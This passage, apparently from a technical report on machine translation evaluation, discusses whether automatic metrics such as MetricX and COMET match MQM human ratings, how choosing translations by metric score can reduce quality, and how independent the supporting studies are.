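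The losses from single-metric selection with Gemini are more sensitive to the weight given to major errors. In the 2020 German ratings, 24% of accuracy errors were major, compared with 2% of fluency errors and 6% of other errors, so a trade of accuracy for style would look better the lower that weight was. The same applies to TranslateGemma's decline in Japanese-to-English translation, where mistranslated names outweighed improvements in other categories. Kovacs and colleagues released their data, so other researchers can test different weights, but the TranslateGemma report gives only total scores.

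### Do metrics agree with raters better than other raters do?

To compare metrics with human raters, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, treated one set of MQM ratings as the correct answer and measured how closely the metrics and other raters matched it. They ensured that no rater contributed to more than one set.

When MQM raters and automatic metrics were compared by their agreement with a reference set of MQM ratings, the raters ranked at or near the top in 2020 but often did not on later test sets. For English to German in 2022, the QE metric MetricX-23-QE-XXL matched the reference ranking of systems with 94.9% accuracy, while two further sets of MQM ratings reached 94.5% and 92.6%. The differences between the three were not significant. For individual translations in 2023, the same metric scored 62.5%, while the three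 human MQM baselines scored between 46.7% and 58.4%.

Proietti and colleagues warn against concluding that metrics have reached human level. The measure for individual translations tends to favor continuous scores over the discrete scores that people give. The 2023 German comparison had only 145 segments, and most of the human baselines there were statistically tied with BLEU, which suggests poor annotation. The test sets may also be too easy, since on one of them a metric that assesses only fluency ranked systems about as well as human ESA raters did. A metric can also score well by reproducing the habits of the raters whose judgments are treated as correct.

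Even if a metric were more accurate than a single rater, it would not be a safe judge of output optimized for it. These tests mostly use translations that were not chosen for their score on that metric, so they hardly measure metric bias. Scoring more segments averages out a rater's random mistakes, which are unrelated to how the translations were chosen, but it does not remove metric bias.

Using MetricX-QE from the same 2023 release to choose translations lowered translation quality in the Gemini study, even though the metric's scores agreed well with raters' scores on ordinary output.

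### How independent is the evidence?

Developers train many metrics on MQM ratings, as Google did with TranslateGemma's AutoMQM reward. A system optimized for such a metric may therefore learn to avoid what MQM raters usually mark, including matters of taste. If raters often overlook a certain kind of error, the metric may overlook it too. The system may then keep making that error, and new raters may miss it.

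Blind spots shared by the metric and the raters would inflate the MQM results of optimized systems, which is a reason for caution about confirmed gains. They would not account for the cases where experts found worse translations, because they would have made those losses look smaller. The raters judged new translations without seeing the metric's scores, so the scores did not influence them. This concern is also weaker for the BLEURT experiments, because BLEURT was trained on WMT's older human ratings, which were not MQM.

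The second concern is that Google researchers built MetricX, adapted MQM for machine translation, and ran the two BLEURT experiments and the evaluations of QE fine-tuning, Gemini and TranslateGemma. Both studies of MQM's reliability by Riley and colleagues also came from Google. These studies share authors, guidelines and error weights, and may share some raters. A mistake in their common procedure could affect all of them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

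The results don't necessarily favor Google's metrics, since the Gemini study reported no benefit from selecting with either version of MetricX. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* provides some outside support, since it came from Carnegie Mellon University, Unbabel and research institutes in Lisbon, and used a different version of MQM. Unbabel develops COMET, so this group also had an interest in the results, but it too reported that reranking with COMET alone produced worse translations. No comparable outside study using MQM has replicated the finding that varied ensembles help a large language model.
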